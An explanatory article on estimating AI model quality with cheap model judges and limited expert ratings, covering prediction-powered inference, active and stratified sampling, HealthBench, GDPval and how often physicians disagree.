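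The next judge can also be the same model with more time to reason. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared small Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, where a judge can check an answer step by step. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions and sometimes made the ratings worse. The paper's router, RACER, learned when to switch reasoning on. On data like its training data, it matched or beat constant reasoning with about half the compute. Larger models may behave differently, but if a judge lacks a fact, such as the danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin, longer reasoning probably won't supply it.

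*The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the furniture retailer Wayfair to check product photos against 11 rules. The system predicts separately whether a model will succeed with and without reasoning, and sends the photo to a person if both seem likely to fail. This avoids paying for a stronger judge that is unlikely to help.

The model alone was right on 68 per cent of photos without reasoning and 69 per cent with it. The full system reached 82.8 per cent and sent 21.7 per cent of photos to people. Lyu and colleagues counted every reviewed photo as correct, so sending the same share to people at random would have reached about 76 per cent. Better selection therefore accounts for roughly 7 points of the improvement. A simpler rule based on the model's own confidence did almost as well, reaching 82.0 per cent and sending 20.0 per cent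 of photos to people. The main advantage of predicting both failures was a lower reasoning cost.

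## Google DeepMind's method for scoring a model with few expert ratings

Wayfair's system had to get each photo right, so it sent people the photos its model was likely to misjudge. A laboratory that wants only a model's average score can leave most of a cheap rater's mistakes uncorrected if it knows how much they shift the average. In the usual method, prediction-powered inference, the cheap rater rates every output and experts rate a random sample of them. The differences between the two sets of ratings show how much to correct the cheap rater's average.

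The method's name dates from 2023, but *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) traces an essentially equivalent method to 2018. With the automatic measures of that time, the 2018 version made human ratings only about 10 per cent more efficient.

Dorner and colleagues also show how badly an uncorrected judge can rank models. Suppose a weak model's answers to yes-or-no questions are used to grade several better models, each of which gets the same questions right plus some others. Every additional correct answer then counts as a mistake, so the best model comes last. On MMLU, a real multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama 3 70B answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly. When its answers replaced the official key, the order of the ten leading models changed substantially.

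### Correcting the cheap average

Angelopoulos and colleagues, who did this work at Google DeepMind, Google Research and the University of California, Berkeley, estimate the score as

score = average over all outputs of [G + (H − G) × ξ / π]

G is the cheap rating, H is the expert's rating, and π is the chance that an expert would rate the output. The symbol ξ is 1 if an expert did rate it and 0 if not. If no expert rated an output, its score is G. If an expert did, its score is G plus the difference H − G divided by π. Dividing by π gives the difference more weight because it also represents similar outputs that no expert saw. Weighting the rechecked smears from higher-risk patients followed the same principle.

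In the earlier example, the judge passed 900 of 1,000 medical answers. Physicians rated a random 100 of the 1,000 and passed 80, while the judge had passed 90 of the same 100. Each answer had a 10 per cent chance of being selected, so each difference between the physicians and the judge counts ten times. The corrected total is 900 + 10 × (80 − 90) = 800, or 80 per cent.

This correction removes the judge's bias however large it is, but its precision depends on how often the judge and physicians disagree. Suppose the judge passed 12 answers that the physicians failed, and failed 2 that they passed. The corrected score would then have a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points, compared with 4.0 from the 100 physician ratings alone, so the judge's 1,000 ratings would add very little precision. If the judge had instead wrongly passed ten answers and wrongly failed none, its bias would be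 the same, but the standard error would be 3.3 points.

### The share of outputs that experts should rate

A laboratory with a fixed budget can send a larger share of outputs to experts, which makes the correction more precise, or rate more outputs in total. If experts rate a random share p, the squared error of the score is

(variance − error + error / p) / number of outputs

The variance is the variance of the expert ratings. For pass-or-fail ratings, it equals the share passed times the share failed, so it is at most 0.25. The error is the average squared difference between cheap and expert ratings, which for pass-or-fail ratings is the disagreement rate.

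The number of outputs is the budget divided by (cheap cost + p × expert cost). Substituting this leaves two terms that depend on p. One, p × expert cost × (variance − error), grows with p, and the other, cheap cost × error / p, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

p = √[(cheap cost / expert cost) × error / (variance − error)]

The formula applies only when the error is below variance × expert cost / (expert cost + cheap cost). Above that limit, the laboratory should use experts alone. If an expert rating costs 100 times as much as a cheap one, the limit is 99 per cent of the variance.

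The table shows what a laboratory would need to match the precision of 1,000 expert ratings at that cost ratio, with an expert variance of 0.25:

| Disagreement | Share p | Outputs rated | Expert ratings | Cost against experts alone | Cost with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 4,800 | 240 | 29% | 28% |
| 20% | 20% | 4,200 | 840 | 88% | 74% |
| 32% | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 94% |

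At 5 per cent disagreement and 20 minutes per rating, the physicians' work falls from 333 hours to 80. At 20 per cent disagreement, most of that saving is lost. Szymanski and colleagues found 32 per cent disagreement between dietitians and a model judge with an expert persona. At that level, the basic rule does not use the judge.

The rule also assumes a large supply of outputs. If it requires ratings of answers to 4,800 medical questions, a laboratory with a fixed set of 1,000 can't follow it. Angelopoulos and colleagues leave the case of a fixed set to future work.

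The last column of the table uses a refinement that multiplies every cheap rating by a weight, λ. A poor judge gets a weight near 0, so its ratings barely affect the score. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that, when cheap ratings are plentiful, the best weight reduces the number of expert ratings needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between cheap and expert ratings.

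If the judge and the experts each pass half the answers, their correlation is 1 − 2 × disagreement. At 32 per cent disagreement, the correlation is 0.36. Its square, about 0.13, is the largest share of expert ratings the judge can save. Paying for the judge's ratings reduces the saving to 6 per cent. Weighting helps more at 20 per cent disagreement, where it lowers the total from 88 to 74 per cent of what expert ratings alone would cost.

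### Sampling more where the judge is likely to be wrong

When experts rate a fixed share of outputs, easy and hard outputs are equally likely to be chosen. In the active version, an output's chance of being chosen is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it. Experts rate every output whose expected error exceeds a threshold.

The square root comes from the same trade-off between cost and error as before. The expected cost of rating an output rises in proportion to its chance of selection, π, while its contribution to the score's error falls in proportion to 1/π. Each doubling of π therefore reduces the error by less than the last, and an output with nine times the expected error should have only three times the chance of selection.

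Suppose a judge is 99 per cent sure of its ratings on half the outputs and 90 per cent sure on the other half, and that these probabilities are accurate. Its expected squared errors are 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01 and 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09, an average of 0.05. With the same costs and variance as in the table, the active rule sends experts about 2 per cent of the first half and 7 per cent of the second. This costs 24 per cent as much as expert-only rating, compared with 29 per cent at a fixed share.

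Every output must have some chance of being sent to an expert, because otherwise experts would never correct the judge's confident mistakes. A tiny chance keeps the score right on average but makes it unstable. If an expert disagrees with the judge on an output that had a 1 per cent chance of selection, that disagreement counts 100 times and moves the score for a set of 1,000 outputs by 10 percentage points. A confidently wrong judge can therefore make active sampling less precise than sending experts a fixed share of the outputs.

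In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) learn from data how an item's chance of being selected for labeling should depend on uncertainty, instead of assuming that it should rise in direct proportion. They tested the method on chest X-rays, estimating how the odds of an enlarged heart differed between patients above and below 40. The estimate was about as precise as one from a random sample with nearly three times as many labels. The example suits active selection because the younger group was small and the software was likely to be less accurate on it.

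None of these formulas accounts for harm. A fatal dosing error and a harmless slip count equally towards a pass rate, so this sampling is a poor way to choose which individual answers a physician should check before a patient sees them.

### Chatbot Arena and question answering

Angelopoulos and colleagues reported their largest savings in a test where a model, not a person, supplied the expensive ratings. They estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The "strong rater" was the majority verdict of ten evaluations by Gemini 1.5 Flash. The weak rater was Gemma 3 4B, a small model they had trained to predict Gemini's verdicts on other pairs of models.

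To reach a typical error of 5 percentage points, the active rule needed about 40 per cent of the budget that the strong rater alone would have required. On a subset with only the quarter of comparisons where Gemma was most certain and the quarter where it was least certain, the rule needed about 50 per cent. The subset was designed to favour active selection, which did gain more over a fixed share there than on the full set, where the gain was small.

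In these tests, the quantities in the formula came from comparisons between other models. A laboratory evaluating a new kind of task may have no such data, so Angelopoulos and colleagues also tried sending the first 200 outputs to the strong rater and estimating the quantities from those ratings. The improvements were smaller but consistent. At 5 per cent disagreement, the table gives a total of only 240 expert ratings, so the first 200 would use most of them, though they still count towards the final score.

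In a question-answering test, people supplied the strong ratings by judging whether each answer was both correct and supported by the document it cited. The weak rater was an older language model that estimated only whether the document supported the answer. Combining the two kinds of ratings again beat using human ratings alone, but actively selecting which answers people rated was little better than having them rate a fixed share. Active selection often did much better when the researchers gave it the weak rater's true errors, so poor uncertainty estimates were limiting its performance. A laboratory without good uncertainty estimates loses little by starting with a fixed share.

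### Sorting outputs by the judge's score

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, used human ratings to compare these methods with a much simpler one. For the simpler method, called stratified sampling, they sorted outputs into ten groups by the judge's score, drew a random sample from each group in proportion to its size, and averaged the human ratings.

Suppose the judge is doubtful about 200 of 1,000 answers. A simple random sample of 100 might include 12 doubtful answers or 28, and the score would vary with that number. A stratified sample always includes 20. If physicians pass 8 of those 20 and 72 of the other 80, the score is 80 per cent. The laboratory never has to treat the judge's ratings as estimates of quality.

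After this sorting, the best correction of the kind used in prediction-powered inference reduced the squared error by only another 1 to 5 per cent in the main tests, which used human ratings for a quarter of the outputs. The groups already contained most of the information in the judge's scores. Sampling some groups more heavily brought larger gains on some datasets but increased the error on others, where people disagreed with a confident judge more than its scores predicted.

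The choice of baseline can also make an active method look better than it is. On question answering, Liu and colleagues' version of one such method beat uniform sampling for 18 of 19 systems, but it beat the simple stratified average for only four. They also found that scoring each system more accurately did not always make it easier to identify the best one. A laboratory that wants a ranking should therefore test whether its sampling plan produces accurate rankings.

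### A judge no better than the model it rates

The encouraging result in the table's 5 per cent row applies to a model that passes only half the time. For a model that passes 95 per cent of the time, the variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. A judge that disagrees with experts on 5 per cent of the answers has an error larger than this variance, so the unweighted rule uses only the expert ratings.

Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge is no better at judging than the model is at its task, the judge can at most halve the number of expert ratings needed, even if its own ratings are free and unlimited.

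For example, suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge makes 50 mistakes when it rates the answers. In the best case, the judge flags all 50 wrong answers and its mistakes are all false alarms, so half of its flags are mistaken. The squared correlation between its ratings and the experts' is then 0.47, which reduces the number of expert ratings needed by 47 per cent. If the judge instead misses 25 wrong answers and raises 25 false alarms, the reduction is only 22 per cent.

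The proof assumes that:

- ratings are pass or fail;
- experts rate a uniformly random sample;
- the method is unbiased and uses only the ratings, without modelling which prompts are hard;
- the judge agrees with experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts. Their proof covers only prediction-powered inference, not every unbiased method.

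The last assumption makes most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. If judging is easier, for example because a specialised evaluator has plenty of training data, the limit rises. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could cut the number of expert ratings needed to a quarter. Stratified or active sampling may also exceed the limit, although Dorner and colleagues found that combining stratification with a judge rarely more than doubled the value of the expert ratings on strong models.

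The limit held in tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a chatbot test with expert verdicts. With pass-or-fail ratings, a judge more than doubled the value of the true labels only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, the gain was often far less than double. Those models are now obsolete, but the mathematics also applies to newer ones and to crowd workers. If generalist raters judge medical answers less accurately than the model answers the questions, their ratings can't replace more than half of the physician ratings needed to estimate the model's average score.

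### Watching the score as ratings arrive

A laboratory may want to stop paying experts as soon as the score is precise enough. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval isn't valid for this, because each check of the results is another chance to stop when they happen to be misleading. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an interval that remains valid however often the laboratory checks.

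The method starts by sending people a random sample of outputs until it has 30 human ratings. It then uses those ratings and several model judges to learn which outputs' human ratings are hardest to predict, and samples those outputs more heavily. Every output keeps a minimum chance of selection. On Chatbot Arena, this time with human verdicts, the method needed about 870 human ratings to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative.

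However, being free to stop at any time requires more human ratings. If the laboratory fixes the number of ratings in advance and checks the result only once, an ordinary 95 per cent interval of the same width needs at most about 385 human ratings and no judge. A laboratory that knows how precise a score it needs would usually do better to fix the number.

Most methods also assume that earlier results don't influence which outputs or models people rate next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to leaderboards that use earlier votes to choose each pair of models.

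### Dividing the budget among several cheap raters

Laboratories can usually choose among several judges at different prices. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to choose which judges to use, how often to use them, and which of them should rate the same outputs. Three of the researchers also worked on the cost formula above.

One possible plan is to correct a cheap judge's score in stages. Suppose the cheap judge passes 88 per cent of 10,000 answers. On 1,000 of them, a more expensive judge passes 4 percentage points fewer than the cheap one. On 100, physicians pass 5 points fewer than the expensive judge. The estimated score is 88 − 4 − 5 = 79 per cent. The expensive judge is worth its price only if its ratings follow the physicians' closely enough to make the last correction more precise.

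The method first estimates how the ratings vary together, using outputs that every rater has judged. It then finds the combination of samples and weights with the smallest expected error for the budget. It can also treat the number of expert ratings as fixed and optimise only the spending on judges, which suits a laboratory whose physicians have no time to rate more outputs.

In three tests with 250 fully labelled outputs each, the method had a lower error than using any single judge or always using all of them. It relied mainly on cheap judges when the budget was small and added more expensive ones when it was larger. On Chatbot Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro without extended reasoning was never the best single choice, because its verdicts matched people's no more closely than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash's did. On mathematical proofs, longer reasoning made a judge more accurate but did not generally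 reduce its bias, so the laboratory would still have needed the correction. In the third test, on biographies, the "true" labels came from five votes by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so only the first two tests show how well the method recovers labels that don't come from a model.

*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) considers a related problem, in which the laboratory wants an accurate score for each answer. The laboratory knows what each judge costs but has to learn along the way how much each judge's ratings vary.

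### Planning the number of expert ratings

Chen and colleagues give formulas that use the squared correlation to calculate in advance how many expert ratings a laboratory needs to detect a change of a given size. The laboratory enters the share of answers it expects to be faulty, the share of faulty answers the judge catches, and the share of sound answers the judge passes.

Suppose a medical model has been passing 80 per cent of the time, and the laboratory wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of 5 percentage points, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Physicians alone would have to rate about 500 answers, which takes 167 hours at 20 minutes each. If a judge catches 70 per cent of faulty answers and wrongly fails 5 per cent of sound ones, the squared correlation between its ratings and the physicians' is 0.46. About 270 physician ratings are then enough, and they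 take 91 hours.

Comparing two models depends on a different correlation. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that when both models answer the same prompts, the number of expert ratings saved depends on how well the judge predicts the difference between the two expert scores on each prompt. A judge whose scores reflect how hard a prompt is, but not which model handled it better, would save few ratings. A judge could still save many if it consistently favoured the answer that experts scored lower, because the weight λ can be negative.

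All these plans depend on the judge's accuracy on the model under evaluation, which may differ from its accuracy on earlier models. The agreement rate is not a reliable guide to how many expert ratings a judge will save. The judge in the planning example and the generalist in the first table of 100 medical answers both agree with physicians on 90 per cent of answers. The judge saves 46 per cent of the physicians' ratings, but the generalist would save only 15 per cent, and a rater who passed every answer unread would save none.

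## HealthBench and GDPval: experts who write the marking scheme and experts who mark

Prediction-powered inference still needs experts to rate some outputs from every new model. For OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, physicians wrote marking schemes and a model applies them, so scoring another model takes no physician time. For OpenAI's GDPval, released later that year, professionals compare each model's work with another professional's. Other developers ask experts to label examples, then build a cheaper judge that imitates those labels.

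### Points for a medical answer

HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations about health. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese medical benchmark, puts the physicians' contribution at 48,562 criteria written by 262 people, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. A model judge reads the conversation and the answer and decides, one criterion at a time, whether the answer meets it. The score for the answer is

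score = points for all the criteria it meets / sum of the positive points available

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to a public version of the test, illustrates this with a woman who has type 2 diabetes, is about to start insulin, and fears needles and low blood sugar. The criteria and the first answer below come from that illustration, and the other two answers are invented:

| Criterion | Points | Complete and accurate | Complete, with an invented fact | Accurate but incomplete |
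|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why insulin is needed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains safety monitoring | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Refers dosing to a professional | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Is too technical | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 22/22 = 100% | 14/22 = 64% | 9/22 = 41% |

The invented fact loses more points than any single omission, but the answer that contains it still scores higher than the honest, incomplete one. *ClinConsensus* calls this a compensatory score, because good points offset bad ones, and uses a threshold in its own benchmark instead. The physicians could not fully prevent this by choosing larger penalties, because the maximum is 10 points. In a conversation with 40 positive points, an otherwise perfect answer with that penalty still scores 75 per cent.

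The formula also favours thorough answers. According to Inspect Evals, 39 per cent of the criteria concern completeness and 33 per cent accuracy. Physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 13 per cent, against 49 per cent for the models of April 2025. Part of that gap is probably because physicians wrote short replies, which can be safe and useful but still miss most of the points.

The main attraction is the saving in expert time. Physicians would need 1,667 hours to read all 5,000 answers from one model at 20 minutes each, and as long again for the next model. Having experts write the criteria also seems worthwhile. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of marking schemes, cites a benchmark on which judges became about 27 per cent more accurate when expert-written criteria replaced model-written ones.

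### Checking the grader against physicians

Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation. Another 34 "consensus" criteria cover behaviour that physicians agreed was important across many conversations, such as recognising an emergency or asking for missing information. OpenAI used these to test its judge, GPT-4.1. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the data contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer checked against one criterion.

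GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709. F1 combines two shares. Precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that physicians shared, and recall is the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the judge also gave:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The averaging matters because physicians considered the criterion met 77 per cent of the time. A judge that always said "met" would agree with them that often, but its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", giving a macro F1 of 0.44.

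GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 means it matched physicians about as well as they matched one another, since their own macro F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation. However, the check covers only the 34 consensus criteria, so it does not measure how well the judge applies the tens of thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations. Those could be easier to apply because they are more specific, or harder because fewer physicians discussed them. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites older research on school assessment in which raters interpreted vague criteria differently or fell back on a general impression.

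The choice of judge can also change the scores. Inspect Evals ran HealthBench on 250 conversations with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and OpenAI's o3 scored 50.5 per cent instead of the original 60. On the consensus criteria, three other models failed 19 to 22 per cent of the time, compared with 8 to 12 per cent in OpenAI's results. The samples and some model versions also differed, so the judge may not explain the whole change. Even so, a laboratory shouldn't compare HealthBench scores from different judges.

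### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI's successor to the test uses questions from clinicians instead of the general public. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases, each with its own criteria developed by physicians. The score is adjusted for length, since a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion. About a third of the cases come from physicians who were looking for weaknesses in models, and the hardest conversations are over-represented by a factor of 3.5, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). A score of 60 therefore doesn't mean that a model handles 60 per cent of ordinary clinical questions well.

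| Answers from | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 | Vellum |

The first three scores come from OpenAI's launch of the benchmark, as reported by The Decoder, and the next two from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). Vellum, a software company, gives the figure for GPT-6 Astra in a blog post on the September 2026 release. OpenAI both built the test and competes in it, so the small lead over Claude Fable 5 deserves some caution. The physicians' score of 43.7 shows how demanding the marking scheme is. Either the models' answers are better than those of most physicians, or the criteria reward things that physicians leave out of a note to a colleague. The score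 doesn't show which explanation is right, but physicians could find out by comparing the two sets of answers without knowing their origin.

### GDPval: professionals compare finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses that kind of comparison. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In one task, an audio technician has to draw up a one-page stage plan for a touring band. Professionals needed an average of almost seven hours for each of the 220 tasks that OpenAI published.

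Before a task entered the set, a generalist reviewer checked that it followed the project's rules. A specialist in the occupation then checked that it was realistic and that a colleague could complete it with the files provided, and a third reviewer worked with the author on revisions. This division of labour is sensible because a generalist can spot a missing file, which leaves the specialist more time for questions only a specialist can answer.

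A professional from the same occupation marks the results by reading the request and reference files, then ranking two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Removing the labels did not fully hide the source of each piece, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

Expert grading is expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three attempts from each model on each task and had three people grade each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. An expert's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at median US wages. If every comparison took that long, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost $170,000, or $340,000 at Mercor's average rate. Later comparisons on the same task were presumably faster, but even at an hour each, the total would be nearly 2,000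 hours.

The professionals agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. The measure gives a comparison 1 if the model's work wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it loses, and then calculates

agreement = 1 − |first grader's score − second grader's score|

A grader could get at least 50 per cent without opening the files by calling every comparison a tie, so 71 per cent is at most 21 points above that baseline.

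At publication, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human's work in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. Aigazine later reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 Thinking, against 38.8 per cent for GPT-5. These win rates count every loss equally, however bad, so Patwardhan and colleagues had other professionals re-rate a sample of GPT-5's losses. About 29 per cent of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3 per cent that were catastrophic, for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

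### Model judges take over from the professionals

Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the professionals 66 per cent of the time, while the professionals agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. The grader therefore got about three-quarters of the way from 50 per cent to human agreement. It came closest to human agreement when grading models from other companies and did worse on capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. It could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for example because they required internet access or a programming language other than Python. Patwardhan and colleagues released the grader but still recommended human experts.

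GDPval-AA, the best-known successor to GDPval, uses AI models instead of expert graders. It is run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and compares models with each other on the 220 published tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each comparison is judged by one of three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5. The results become Elo ratings, in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1,857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1,856). These three are effectively tied, because the margins of error are about 26 points each way.

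OpenAI's July 2026 results for GPT-5.6 give a GDPval-AA score in place of the professionals' verdicts reported in earlier releases. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the work of human experts stood at about 1,000 in the version OpenAI used. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748. Taken literally, that lead means the judges would prefer the model's work in nearly 99 per cent of comparisons. In March 2026 OpenAI had reported that professionals judged the work of an older model, GPT-5.4, at least as good as a human's in about 83 per cent of comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol is probably better, so some of the rise is likely to be real. But the three judges may also like the way models write and format documents more than professionals do, and only a new round of expert comparisons could show how much that contributes. The current version of GDPval-AA fixes its scale to a DeepSeek model instead, so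 its ratings no longer give a direct comparison with people.

### Judges built from expert labels

Experts may be able to make a judgement consistently even if they can't explain it as a list of criteria, which is the argument for collecting their labels and training a judge on them. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, tried this at the investment firm Bridgewater with the AI company Thinking Machines. Their six tasks involved sorting documents, which is a similar problem to rating a model's answers. In one, the model had to decide whether a news article would matter to a senior investor. An article about share prices falling after a threat of new tariffs on China would matter, but one about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland would not.

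Five frontier models averaged 48 per cent accuracy across the six tasks when given a plain description of each. Bridgewater's experts then wrote detailed instructions and reframed some of the questions. For news, they replaced "relevant or not" with three labels, so that a small company's stock market listing could be labelled relevant but uninteresting. Average accuracy rose to 77 per cent, just short of the 80 per cent the investors required before relying on a system. Automatic methods for improving the instructions did not improve accuracy further. Su and colleagues then trained an open model on expert labels and report that it beat every frontier model they tested, at a fraction of the cost.

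Both companies have an interest in this result. Thinking Machines sells the training service used in the experiment, and Bridgewater supplied the labels, the tasks and the winning model. An answer counted as correct if it matched what Bridgewater's investors would say, so the training partly taught one firm's taste. Other laboratories may find more use in the less advertised finding that written instructions alone removed more than half of the errors. Writing instructions takes far less expert time than producing a training set.

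Goldfarb and colleagues at Forum AI, whose business is building such judges, refined a judge step by step until it reproduced expert labels on AI news answers. They did this without training a model's weights. The judge's F1 on held-out sources was 0.81 for the type of source and 0.97 for whether a state controlled the outlet, and its F1 for the neutrality of an answer was 0.86. Its kappa with the experts in spotting poor sources was 0.79, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for judges that two AI coding agents built without expert help.

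That comparison is unfair to the coding agents, which never saw the experts' definition of a poor source. A fairer one would have used a frontier model given the experts' written standards but none of the refinement. Bridgewater's results suggest that such a model would have closed much of the gap. The refined judge also agreed with the experts much less on whole answers than on single sources. The rank correlation between its scores and theirs was 0.76 for sources and 0.37 for answers, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

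Two experts labelled about 230 sources for building the judge and 150 for testing it, but most of the expert time went into several hundred hours of interviews across several fields. Forum AI derived its standards from these interviews, and the standards have to be rewritten for each new field. An expert-trained judge is therefore more like HealthBench than it first appears, because someone still has to work out what a good answer is.

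### When a judge can stand in for an expert

Goldfarb and colleagues stopped refining their judge when it was about as consistent with experts as experts were with each other. In 2025 Calderon, Reichart and Dror formalized this idea as the alternative annotator test, which needs at least three human annotators. The test leaves out one annotator and compares, item by item, how well the model judge and that annotator agree with the others. It repeats this for each annotator.

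Suppose three lawyers and an automated judge mark 100 answers, and the test compares the judge's and the first lawyer's marks with those of the other two lawyers. The judge is closer to the other two on 20 answers, the first lawyer is closer on 25, and they tie on 55. Ties count for both, so the judge does at least as well on 75 answers and the lawyer on 80, which leaves the judge five points behind. The judge can still win because the test allows a margin for the money and time it saves. The suggested margin for experts is 20 points, and with 100 answers, a true gap that large is unlikely enough to rule out. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

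The suggested margin is only 10 points for crowd workers but larger for experts, because replacing an expert saves more money and so is said to justify a larger loss of quality. This is reasonable for budgeting but not for safety, since laboratories hire experts mainly in fields where mistakes do the most harm. GDPval's automated grader trailed the professionals by five points and might well pass under such a margin, yet its developers don't consider it a full substitute.

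LEXam, a benchmark made from law school exams, used the test on a panel of model judges, and the panel passed against three legal experts. A 2026 study of a Polish medical exam was less reassuring. Its model judge had a kappa of 0.649, which many researchers would call substantial agreement, but it still missed errors, and kappa doesn't show how many. If 20 of 100 answers are faulty, a judge that misses 9 of them and raises no false alarms has a kappa of about 0.65. So does a judge that catches all 20 but wrongly flags 14 sound answers, though a hospital could work with only the second judge.

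Passing the alternative annotator test doesn't settle this either, because the test counts every disagreement equally. A pass is good evidence that a judge can replace an expert in a large set of ordinary ratings. To estimate an average score, a laboratory may not need a judge that passes, since it can correct the judge's bias with a few expert ratings. But before letting a judge clear individual medical answers, a laboratory should also test it on answers with known dangerous faults and count the ones it misses. This takes many examples, because a judge that catches all of 60 such faults could still miss 5 per cent of them in general.

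### Why physicians disagree

All these comparisons use experts as the standard, but experts often disagree. In the HealthBench data, physicians gave different verdicts on 22.5 per cent of cases. They judged most criteria to be met, so much of their agreement would have arisen by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, is only about 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness between physicians explained little of the disagreement. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts and the criterion for 15.8 per cent, which left 81.8 per cent unexplained. They treat this remainder as noise in the physicians' judgement, but some of it reflects real differences between answers, since some meet a criterion and others don't. The 22.5 per cent disagreement rate implies that disagreement about the same case makes up roughly 64 per cent of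 the variation. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, so a laboratory would gain little by screening out eccentric raters.

Medical specialty explained little of the disagreement too. No two of the 26 specialties differed significantly in how often physicians disagreed. Physicians were also no more likely to agree when they judged cases in what seemed to be their own specialty. This last result is weak because the data didn't include each physician's specialty, so Borgohain and Mariathas inferred it from the kinds of conversation each one had mostly judged. The result doesn't show that a family doctor judges an answer about heart surgery as well as a surgeon would, partly because two physicians who agree can both be wrong.

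Missing information mattered more. The disagreement rate was 28.0 per cent for conversations that other physicians had marked as lacking context or ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2 per cent where nothing was uncertain. Where medicine had no settled answer, the rate was almost the same, at 13.4 per cent. Perhaps physicians easily agree that an answer should admit uncertainty, but find it harder to agree when they have to guess at missing details, such as which medicines a patient takes. However, missing information explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, so adding context to every conversation would leave most of it in place.

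Some of the rest may come from individual physicians judging inconsistently. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists repeated their first diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time when they reviewed the same borderline breast biopsies again. No physician judged a HealthBench case twice, so the size of this effect there is unknown.

### What a second opinion is worth

If every case has a correct verdict and physicians err independently, a 22.5 per cent disagreement rate means that each physician is wrong about 12.9 per cent of the time:

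disagreement = 2 × error × (1 − error) = 2 × 0.129 × 0.871 ≈ 0.225

A second physician disagrees with the first in 22.5 per cent of cases, which shows that one of them is wrong but not which one. If a third physician settles those cases, the error rate falls to 4.6 per cent. This takes 1.225 extra readings per case, one for the second opinion and 0.225 for the third. For an answer about chemotherapy, the extra readings are probably worth paying for. In practice the gain would be smaller, because physicians can also make the same mistake. For example, when the conversation doesn't include the patient's kidney function, all three have to guess.

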